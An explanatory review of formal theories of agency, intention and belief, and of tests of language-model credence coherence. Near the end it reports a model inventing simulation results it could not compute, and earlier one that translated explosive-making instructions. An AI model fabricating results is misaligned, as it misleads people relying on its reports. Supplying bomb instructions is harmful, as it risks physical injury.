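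Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks were inexpressible. Such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even if no single reward function works in both. Abel and Ho restate the main theorem as though every finite environment had an inexpressible task, which is too strong. If there is only one state, a designer can make any set of actions best by giving each of them a reward of 1 and the others 0.

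The shopper's problem disappears if the state also records the colour of his trousers, because the second shop can then reward a contrasting jacket. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when such extra memory is unnecessary. They start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. The preferences must satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

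- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. It requires that putting the same experience t in front of two histories multiply the difference between their values by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. They proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r with

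u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The shopper violates the fifth axiom because he prefers a blue jacket after buying black trousers and a black jacket after buying blue trousers. If his preferences satisfy only the first four axioms, a reward can still represent them, but it may have to depend on the whole history.

Some goals violate the earlier axioms, and more memory doesn't help with those. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service whose average safety score is at least 0. Service A has speed 1 and safety score 0. Service B has speed 3 but safety score −1, so the company prefers A. Now suppose the company must combine either A or B with service C, which has speed 0 and safety score 1, running each service in the pair half the time. The mixture with B has an average speed of 1.5 and just meets the safety requirement, while the mixture with A has an average speed of only 0.5.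 The company now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence.

One can defend the axiom by saying that the company should state how much speed a unit of safety is worth. Or one can keep the constraint and use several rewards instead of a single number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there are several Markov rewards that together characterise it. For example, the shopper could have one reward that counts blue items and another that counts black ones, and require each total to be at least 1.

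### Combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not"

The traveller's policy for coffee didn't help with her combined goal because it covered only the best café for coffee. In *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) avoid this loss of information by having an agent learn an extended value function, which gives the value of heading for each possible goal separately, including goals that the current task doesn't reward.

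The agent can then combine tasks without further learning. For each goal, the value of "A or B" is the higher of the values of A and B, and the value of "A and B" is the lower. For "not A", the agent swaps the values of wanted and unwanted goals.

Take a building with four rooms, where each step has a reward of −0.1. Stopping in a wanted room has a reward of 2, and stopping in an unwanted one has a reward of −0.1. The agent is in the bottom right room and has learned two tasks, "a top room" and "a left room". With invented distances, the values are:

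| Room | Steps away | Top | Left | Top and left | Top or left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top right | 4 | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Bottom left | 4 | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Bottom right | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

For "top and left", the highest value is 1.2, so the agent goes to the top left room. An ordinary value function would have kept only the best value for each task. That value is 1.6 for both tasks, and nothing would show that the two values belong to different rooms. The two learned tasks can be combined into 16 tasks, one for each set of rooms the agent might want. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also trained an agent in a video game to collect blue objects and to collect squares. It could then collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

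The method makes strong assumptions. All the tasks must share the same states, actions and transitions, and the transitions must be deterministic. Rewards may differ between tasks only at the goals, where a task ends, and each goal must have one of two possible rewards.

Under these assumptions, *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that the agent needs only two extended value functions, one for a task that rewards every goal and one for a task that rewards none. For each goal in a new task, the agent copies the values from the first function if the task rewards that goal and from the second if it doesn't. The logical operations therefore only select a set of goals, each of which the agent already knows how to reach.

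This arrangement can fail when the outcomes of actions depend on chance. Suppose one lever takes the agent to room A with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end, and a second lever does the same for room B. A third takes it to A or B with probability 0.5 each. The third lever is worse than the first for reaching A and worse than the second for reaching B, but it is the best choice if either room will do. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that, in the worst case, every non-empty set of goals requires a different best action, so 20 goals could require over a million. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that their method stayed optimal or very close to optimal in some environments with chance. In Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's tests with 16 rooms, combined policies were close to optimal when the agent rarely slipped, and fell further short of optimal as slips became more common.

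"And" also has a different meaning in the Boolean algebra than in Act. In Act, an agent that wants A and B visits both, like the rat that wants three separate cheeses. In the Boolean algebra, the task ends at the first goal the agent reaches, so "and" requires a single goal that fits both descriptions, such as an object that is both blue and square.

### Goals in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic can express the rat's goal because its formulas describe whole sequences of states. It adds operators such as "next", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. The rat's goal is to eventually reach the big cheese, eventually reach the blue one and eventually reach the pink one. The shopper's goal is to eventually buy something black and eventually buy something blue.

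Like any all-or-nothing goal, such a formula can't express degrees of success. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that when policies and environments are deterministic, a formula can divide policies into only two classes, whereas rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can rank three classes. But temporal logic can express an ordering with the same form as the shopper's, which a Markov reward can't, so neither language can express everything the other can.

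Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe Skill Machines, a system that combines the Boolean algebra with temporal logic. A small state machine tracks how much of the formula the agent has satisfied and selects a Boolean task for each stage. To bring coffee to an office without walking on the decorations, the agent first carries out "coffee and no decorations", then "office and no decorations". If the agent always finished each stage by the quickest route, it could still make the traveller's mistake of choosing the café nearest to the hotel.

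*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller part of temporal logic to define the goals in its main theorem. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of simple goals that the agent must achieve in order. A composite goal is a choice between sequential goals, and its depth is the length of the longest one. Act combines goals in the same two ways, but Richens and colleagues evaluate an agent by its probability of success and ignore the cost of succeeding.

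Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a sequence of actions, each of which must have the right result. If it takes five steps that each work with probability 0.9, the robot completes it with probability 0.59. The paper describes the robot as weighing this against its chance of finding an engineer. Its definitions don't quite support that description, because the robot only has to find an engineer "eventually", with no deadline, and is assumed to be able to get from any state to any other. A robot that kept looking would therefore find an engineer with probability 1. The designer could create a trade-off by requiring the robot to find one at the next step, or the one after that, and so on up to a limit. Each extra step would add to the depth of the goal.

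### Pooling several agents into one

All these methods combine the goals of a single agent. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) combine whole agents and ask when each would be better off as part of the larger one. They represent an agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, which serves as both its beliefs and its preferences. In their main results, an outcome's utility is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. They chose this utility because training a language model maximises the log-probability of its training text. It means that an agent can't consider an outcome likely and also dislike it, whereas credence and utility are usually separate.

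The combined agent's distribution is a logarithmic pool:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … / Z

The weights β are non-negative and sum to 1, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes and two members disagree about their probabilities, no choice of positive weights can benefit one member without harming the other. A member gains only when the pooled probability of the outcome it favours is higher than its own, but the pooled probability always lies between the two members' probabilities. If the members give outcome A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, equal weights produce a pooled probability of 0.79, so the second member gains and the first loses. If they favour different outcomes, the pooled probability of each member's favoured outcome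 is lower than that member's own, so both lose.

With three outcomes, both can gain. Take two members that strongly favour Cardiff and disagree only about the alternatives:

| | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam | First member's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.36 |
| Second member | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.32 |
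| Simple average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

The pool gives less probability to the cities they disagree about and more to the one they both favour. By symmetry, the second member gains as much as the first. A simple average makes both worse off, and Lee and colleagues prove that no weighted average can benefit one member without harming another. For some groups, no logarithmic pool with positive weights benefits every member either.

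Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a pool while one of its sub-agents loses. They give the example of a person whose aims fit those of a productive group, but whose desire to sleep does not.

It is harder to say whether a real neural network contains such sub-agents. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be divided into any number of different sub-agents, so being able to divide it is no evidence that the network works that way. They accept that the components in their theory need not match any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model.

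## How beliefs, goals and intentions are inferred from a system

In the tiger problem, an agent that opens the left-hand door may want the prize and believe the tiger is on the right, or it may want to meet the tiger and believe the tiger is on the left. An observer who sees only the choice of door can't tell which. To find out, the observer could watch the agent in other situations, change its environment, give it new instructions or look inside it. Methods for attributing beliefs and goals differ mainly in which of these they use.

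### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described different ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An observer who takes what he called the physical stance works out what the computer's circuits will do. An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and predicts the move that would best serve that goal. Dennett held that an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, and he thought it more productive for some systems than for others.

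*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of the intentional stance. The observer starts with the system's complete policy, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of inputs, including inputs the system has never received. The observer then identifies the set of imagined environments for which that policy is optimal, meaning that it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once. Each environment responds to the system's actions with sensor readings and registers whether the system has succeeded, which the system can't observe. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and goal together, and it needn't resemble the real environment.

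A thermostat turns on a heater whenever the room is below 20°C. An observer can say that it wants to keep the room warm and believes that the heater will do so. But the observer can also say that it believes it can succeed only if it never departs from its usual switching pattern. A contrived attribution like this can be made for any deterministic system, and it makes the system's actual behaviour the only optimal behaviour. A system that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal, because if its behaviour is optimal, so is each of the deterministic policies it mixes. It still has a trivial interpretation, for example that it believes success is impossible whatever it does.

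Being optimal for some goal therefore doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed a Bayesian test of whether a system's behaviour is better explained by its pursuing a goal or by its merely mapping inputs to outputs. McGregor and colleagues see their theorem as a challenge for such tests, which would have to give contrived goals a low prior probability, or any deterministic device could pass.

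An observer can also explain the same behavior with different combinations of beliefs and goals. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. Its first step either succeeds and takes it to room X, with probability 0.9, or fails and takes it to room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Button A would bring another success in X, and button B would bring a first success in Y. The agent should press B, which guarantees at least one success, whereas A would leave it with none a tenth of the time.

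An observer can describe this agent as certain that it is in Y, although its evidence supports X. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating beliefs "value-laden filtering", because the agent conditions on not having succeeded yet as well as on what it has observed. The observer can instead attribute to the agent a credence of 0.9 in X and a goal for which only the first success counts, which predicts the same behaviour.

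McGregor and colleagues show that beliefs that update by value-laden filtering can't always be attributed to an agent with limited memory. One example is a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed a junction, and who may do best by choosing at random. The framework doesn't rank attributions by how natural or useful they are, so it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance works better for some systems than for others. It also can't distinguish a belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar from a belief that the square of their number is 49.

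### The causal definition of intention

An observer who can change the environment can learn more about an agent's intentions than one who can only watch. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an act if some other act would be at least as good for the agent, provided that the other act were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In their main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but that isn't why he starts it.

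The definition uses a structural causal influence model. The model consists of a diagram with arrows showing how an agent's decision, chance events and utilities influence one another, functions that specify each influence, and probabilities for the background conditions. Suppose the insurance payment adds 10 to Bob's utility, losing the garage subtracts 4, and he doesn't care about the car.

| What leaving the garage alone would guarantee | Utility of leaving it alone | Utility of burning it |
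|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 |
| The insurance payment | 10 | 6 |
| The destruction of Alice's car | 0 | 6 |

If Bob could get the money without destroying the garage, he would rather keep the garage, so he intends to get the money. If the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, that would give him no reason to leave the garage alone, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

An agent may also act for several reasons at once. Suppose Bob hates Alice and values the loss of her car at 5, which makes burning the garage worth 11. He would still burn it if only the money were guaranteed. If both outcomes were guaranteed, he would leave the garage alone, because doing so would be worth 15. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that would change the agent's choice if they were all guaranteed, and that contains no smaller set that would do the same. The agent intends every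 outcome in such a set, so Bob intends both the money and the loss of the car. If he valued the loss of the car at only 1, guaranteeing the money would be enough to stop him, and the loss of the car would be a welcome side effect.

This rule can violate agglomeration. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but she wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so giving is worth 7. Any two benefits would be worth 8 if she could have them without giving, so each pair is a smallest sufficient set. Alice intends each benefit and each pair of benefits, but not all three together.

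In the general definition, the agent follows a policy π and could have followed an alternative π̂. The condition is

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π)

where no smaller set than Y would do. The model fixes the outcomes only under certain background conditions. For example, a recommender system may gain utility whenever a user keeps watching, and some users fall asleep with the app running. The system can intend to keep the other users watching, but not the sleeping ones, because their videos would have continued whatever it recommended. Ward and colleagues criticise an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which can imply that the system intends only the outcome with the sleeping users if that happens to be the best one for it.

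In the subjective version of the definition, the causal model represents what the agent believes. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian who, unknown to him, is his uncle. In Louis's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are different people, so he didn't intentionally cause his uncle's death by running over the pedestrian. An observer must already know the agent's beliefs and utilities to apply this version.

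The behavioural version needs only the agent's responses to changes in its actual environment. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If Bob puts away his matches on learning that the insurer will pay anyway, he intended to get the money.

Ward and colleagues prove that the subjective and behavioural versions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, which means that it maximises expected utility under every possible intervention, and it must depart from the alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better. The second condition would matter if Bob placed no value on the garage. Burning the garage and leaving it alone would then both be worth 10 once the money was guaranteed. Bob intended to get the money by the subjective definition, but if he burned the garage anyway, the observer would see no change in his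 behaviour.

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far end kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason on its own for the agent's behaviour, though testing every larger set of outcomes was infeasible. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so getting the coin was intended.

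An intervention can change an agent's behaviour for reasons other than its intentions. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. But perhaps it hadn't recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named C-4, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. The added sentence was supposed to fix only what the user knew, but it also gave the model new information, which is hard to avoid in a written prompt.

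The behavioural definition also applies to very simple systems. A thermostat counts as having intended to warm a room because it leaves its heater off if someone warms the room with a fire. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a wide range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

### Measuring intention in an MDP

Courts and accident investigators often need to know how strongly the evidence supports an intention. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a measure for agents in MDPs, which he and several co-authors had first published in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). It requires a model of the environment, the agent's policy and a set of states that might be the agent's goal. For each state the agent passes through, software computes the highest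 and lowest probabilities of reaching the goal under any policy in a comparison class, P_max and P_min, and the probability under the agent's own policy, P_π. Then

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much difference the agent could make, and the intention quotient measures how far it used that influence to reach the goal. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the possible goal is a collision:

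| Road | P_min | P_max | P_π | Agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Icy | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Cano Córdoba averages the quotients, weighting each by agency, which gives 0.72 for the two states. The icy road gets little weight because the driver could hardly affect what happened there.

He tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocked the driver's view and a puddle made the road slippery. He had programmed the driver to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The intention quotient along the path to the collision was 0.73, but the average agency was only 0.18, too low to draw any conclusion. The method therefore generated variations of the scenario that kept the same movements leading to a collision, but changed how slippery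 the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there.

He counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that average agency was at least 0.5. He then compared this driver with two others:

| Driver | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Average agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to hit the pedestrian | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
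| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The method gave the intended verdict for the hostile and cautious drivers, but no verdict for the reckless one after 100 scenarios. Cano Córdoba had built all three to behave very differently, so this is more a demonstration than a hard test.

The quotient also depends on which policies are compared. He excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Including them would have lowered the minimum probability of a collision, which would have raised the quotient of any driver whose collision probability was below the maximum.

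Cano Córdoba also defines an agent as committed to a goal if, from some point on, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the goal is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain. This resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, but uses probabilities computed from the model instead of the agent's beliefs.

The measure can't separate goals from side effects. If burning the garage is certain to destroy Alice's car and leaving it alone is certain not to, Bob's quotient for destroying the car is 1, the highest possible, so his quotient for getting the insurance money can't be higher. The causal definition distinguishes the two outcomes because it depends on how Bob would act if one of them were already guaranteed.

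The measure also doesn't account for false beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and speeds up whenever it passes one. By his measure, the car may appear to speed intentionally, although it is trying to keep to the limit. He argues that the measure is still useful for accountability, because the fault has the same effect on other road users as intentional speeding. That is a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, but it doesn't show that the car intended to speed.

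### Recovering a world model from a policy

Measures like the intention quotient use a known environment to learn about an agent's goal. So do inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, and the use of Act to infer desires from a path on a map. Richens and colleagues instead assume that someone gives the agent its goals, and ask what its behaviour reveals about its knowledge of the environment.

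Their agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Suppose that for every composite goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can then use the policy alone to estimate every transition probability P, with an error of at most

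√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an observer obtains the estimates by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and seeing which option it pursues. As a simplified example, suppose a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.7, which the observer doesn't know. The agent will pull the lever ten times, and must first commit to the hatch opening either more than k times or at most k times. An optimal agent chooses "more than 6", which has a probability of 0.65, over "at most 6". But it chooses "at most 7" over "more than 7", which has a probability of only 0.38. From the point at which the agent switches, the observer can infer that the lever works about 70% of the time.

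An imperfect agent may sometimes choose the less probable option. But if δ is small, it can do so only when the options are about equally probable, so its choices still reveal roughly where the switch should be. For P = 0.7, the bounds are:

| Depth of goals | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode an accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for a transition with probability 0.001 is about 0.005, so the estimate could be several times too high.

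The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only pursue goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer may learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent. Suppose only the lever can open the hatch. An agent whose goal is to open the hatch immediately will pull the lever whether it works 1% or 99% of the time.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumption for any δ below 1. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This suggests that the procedure may work when agents only perform well on average, at least in small environments.

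The theorem connects the recovered model to the actual environment, because an agent that achieves many long goals there must have a policy that reflects how that environment works. The intentional stance doesn't provide this connection, so an observer taking it can attribute beliefs about a completely imaginary environment to a thermostat.

However, the theorem proves only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem would also apply to the robot described earlier, which only looks up its actions in a table, if the table covered enough goals and histories. The recovered model describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues can recover the agent's own model if they assume that its behaviour is nearly optimal according to that model, but this assumes that the agent has one. They also leave open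 what happens when part of the environment is hidden, as in the tiger problem.

### Five measures from information theory

In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026) try to recognise intentional action without assuming any goal or model of the environment. They calculate five quantities from a record of events and the agent's actions, based on features that neuroscientists associate with intention in humans.

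| Feature | What the measure captures | Expected value for intentional action |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Uncertainty about the next action, given current events | High |
| Control | How strongly events pointed away from the action the agent took | Above zero |
| Memory | Information that past actions give about the next one | High |
| Endogeny | Information that any single event adds about the next action, given the previous action | Near zero |
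| Complexity | Information that events give together but not separately | Very high |

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely actions have an uncertainty of one bit, and an action that current events completely determine has none. For control, the authors compare the probability of an action α given an event e with its ordinary probability:

i(α; e) = log₂ [ P(α|e) / P(α) ]

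Suppose a commuter usually keeps walking with probability 0.9, but only 0.3 when there is a $20 bill on the ground. If she sees the bill and keeps walking, i is log₂(0.3 / 0.9), or about −1.58. This adds 1.58 bits to her control score, because she did something the bill had made less likely.

Complexity is easiest to see in an agent that presses a button only when two lights have the same colour. If each light is equally likely to be red or green, independently of the other, then seeing one light gives an observer no information about the action, while seeing both gives one bit, which is enough to predict it with certainty.

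Pandžić and colleagues treat intention as a matter of degree, and none of the five features is enough by itself to establish it. For example, a device that alternates between left and right scores highly on memory but has no complexity, because events don't affect it. The researchers predict that agents that plan with a model will score higher on control, memory, endogeny and complexity than agents that learn without one, which will in turn score higher than reflex agents. They haven't yet tested these predictions.

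The definitions seem to have problems. A random agent is supposed to have low endogeny, but no event helps to predict what it will do, so it satisfies the formula's requirement perfectly. Conflict and complexity can also trade off against each other. The agent with the two lights has the highest possible complexity score for a choice between two actions, but its conflict score is zero because an observer who knows the colours can predict its action with certainty. An agent can score highly on both only if its action depends partly on something other than current events, such as earlier events.

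The results also depend on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment. If the two lights are inside a robot, they aren't events in its environment, and the robot's complexity score changes. Pandžić and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to draw this boundary. Even if the measures worked as intended, they would indicate only how intentional an action was, not what its goal was, so they couldn't show whether Bob burned his garage for the money or to destroy the car.

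### Ku's search for a decision algorithm

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project aims to specify human values precisely enough for an AI to act on them. It takes a complete causal model of a human brain and looks for the decision algorithm that the brain implements, including its credences and utilities.

In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), Ku says that a good match requires a function that translates each state of the brain into a state of the algorithm. Letting the brain run and then translating its new state must give the same result as translating its old state and then running the algorithm. For example, if a brain state translates into a credence of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and the person hears the tiger on the left again, the brain's next state should translate into 0.97, the credence the algorithm computes. This condition draws on the philosopher David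 Chalmers's account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, which Ku combines with Dennett's intentional stance.

Almost any algorithm might fit the brain if the translation is complicated enough. Ku therefore prefers an algorithm that compresses the brain's behaviour by giving a short description of how the brain changes from state to state. The algorithm should also explain as much of the brain's activity as possible.

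Finding the shortest description of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their values. A system that maximises a utility function behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that function, and the two descriptions are about equally short. Ku adds a principle of charity, which favours algorithms that have coherent probabilities and choose suitable means to their ends. This excludes the minimising description, under which the system would be choosing the worst means to its ends.

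These conditions can conflict. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A coherent algorithm can't reproduce all three preferences, so it has to treat at least one as an error. The values that Ku's method attributes to him would depend on how much weight it gives to charity relative to fitting his behavior.

The project assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the brains in it. Searching through all possible algorithms and translations would be far beyond any real computer. No program can calculate the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary object, so a working version would need an approximation. Ku's proposal therefore sets a standard for judging attributions but does not yet provide a way to make them. Her replies to comments on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021)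 suggest that a practical system would make its best guess from ordinary data about people.

One commenter argued that what happens inside a system can't fully determine its goals. The same thermostat could be connected to a heater or an air conditioner, and someone who saw only the thermostat wouldn't know whether it was warming or cooling the room. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. On her view, a system refers to things outside itself when attributing thoughts such as "the cause of this sensation" to it better explains how it reasons and behaves. A thermostat doesn't reason this way, so under her theory it would have a goal about its own sensor reading but none about the room.

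The commenter also asked who the explanation has to be better for. A being that knew every physical detail of a brain could predict its behaviour without attributing beliefs or desires to it. Ku's compression condition gives a partial answer, because a description can be shorter whether or not anyone needs it. But such a being would have no practical reason to prefer the shorter description, so Ku has to build that preference into the method.

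## Whether language models have beliefs, utilities and intentions of this kind

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no table of credences or stack of intentions that an engineer could look up, so researchers have to search for such states indirectly. They have better access to a model than Ku would have to a brain. They can ask it the same question thousands of times without it remembering its earlier answers. They can also read its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, and change them to see whether the output changes.

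Almost every result has two other possible explanations. A model trained on human writing may be imitating how people with beliefs and goals write. Its answers may also depend on the format of the question, which would make them weak evidence of what it would do in another task.

### Stated and decoded credences

The traveller in the first example can work out her credence in a cancelled flight by adding the two cells in which the flight doesn't leave, 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. She can also average her conditional credences, 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.17. The law of total probability requires the two results to agree. Potash (2026) tested seven current models on this law in *Latent Coherence*.

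Each question came with a short set of records, such as a news source's past reports. The model gave the probability that a new claim was true, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability that the claim was true if the source was careful and if it was careless. It gave each answer in a separate conversation, so it couldn't adjust one to fit another. Potash calculated the claim's probability from the last three answers and measured how far it was from the model's direct answer in log-odds, where a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Asking some questions in three wordings helped distinguish persistent incoherence from variation between wordings.

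| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent gap is a root mean square over a subset of the questions, so a few large errors can make it bigger than the average gap. The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly scatter around coherent values, so averaging several of them would reduce the inconsistency, but much of Gemini's inconsistency remains however the question is worded.

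The sceptical view that the models are only solving probability exercises explains their results on synthetic questions that state every number, where no model's average gap was above 0.055. It works less well for questions that describe the evidence only in words, such as "most sources are careful", because the model then has to choose the numbers itself and choose matching ones in each conversation. Gemini and Haiku did this well when diagnosing a fault, with gaps of about 0.1, but badly for claims made up of several linked parts, with gaps of 0.64 and 0.80. GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent gap on verbal questions was only 0.11, so it comes close to having a consistent rule for turning evidence into credences, at least for evidence it is shown.

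Results are worse when the prompt contains no evidence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models to forecast real events and looked for sets of bets that would guarantee the model a loss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.35 to a film scoring at least 95% with critics, but only 0.30 to its scoring at least 90%. Somebody could sell the model a $35 bet that pays $100 if the film reaches 95%, and buy from it a $30 bet that pays $100 if the film reaches 90%. That person gains at least $5 whatever the score, because the second bet pays out whenever the first does.

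For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios allowed such bets when the model gave each probability in a separate chat. When it gave them all in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no common representation that persists between conversations. The improvement within a chat is weak evidence that the models have credences, since a model that can read its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them. It isn't clear how much of the improvement in Potash's results is due to newer models and how much to having the evidence in the prompt.

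Filbry and colleagues also tested updating, using invented worlds with eight classes of protein. Each model received the prior probabilities, the probability of each experimental result for each class, and the results so far. Without written reasoning, all five models strayed far from the posterior given by Bayes' rule. After several experiments, they gave the correct class over 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian agent did. With reasoning switched on, the three models that had that option came very close to the exact posterior, and most of their remaining errors were in arithmetic.

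In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement but couldn't run one, and reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent. These models therefore conditionalise by doing the calculation, as a person might with pencil and paper, rather than through an automatic state estimator like the POMDP agent's. More reasoning is not always better, though. Potash's two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok used 7,200 and DeepSeek 16,900.

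Another test is whether a model's expected future credence equals its current credence, as a Bayesian agent's must. In the tiger problem, an agent with credence 0.85 in "left" expects another report of "left" with probability 0.745, which would raise its credence to 0.97. A report of "right" would return it to 0.50. Weighted by their probabilities, these two credences average 0.85. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues that found language models broke this rule in controlled experiments.

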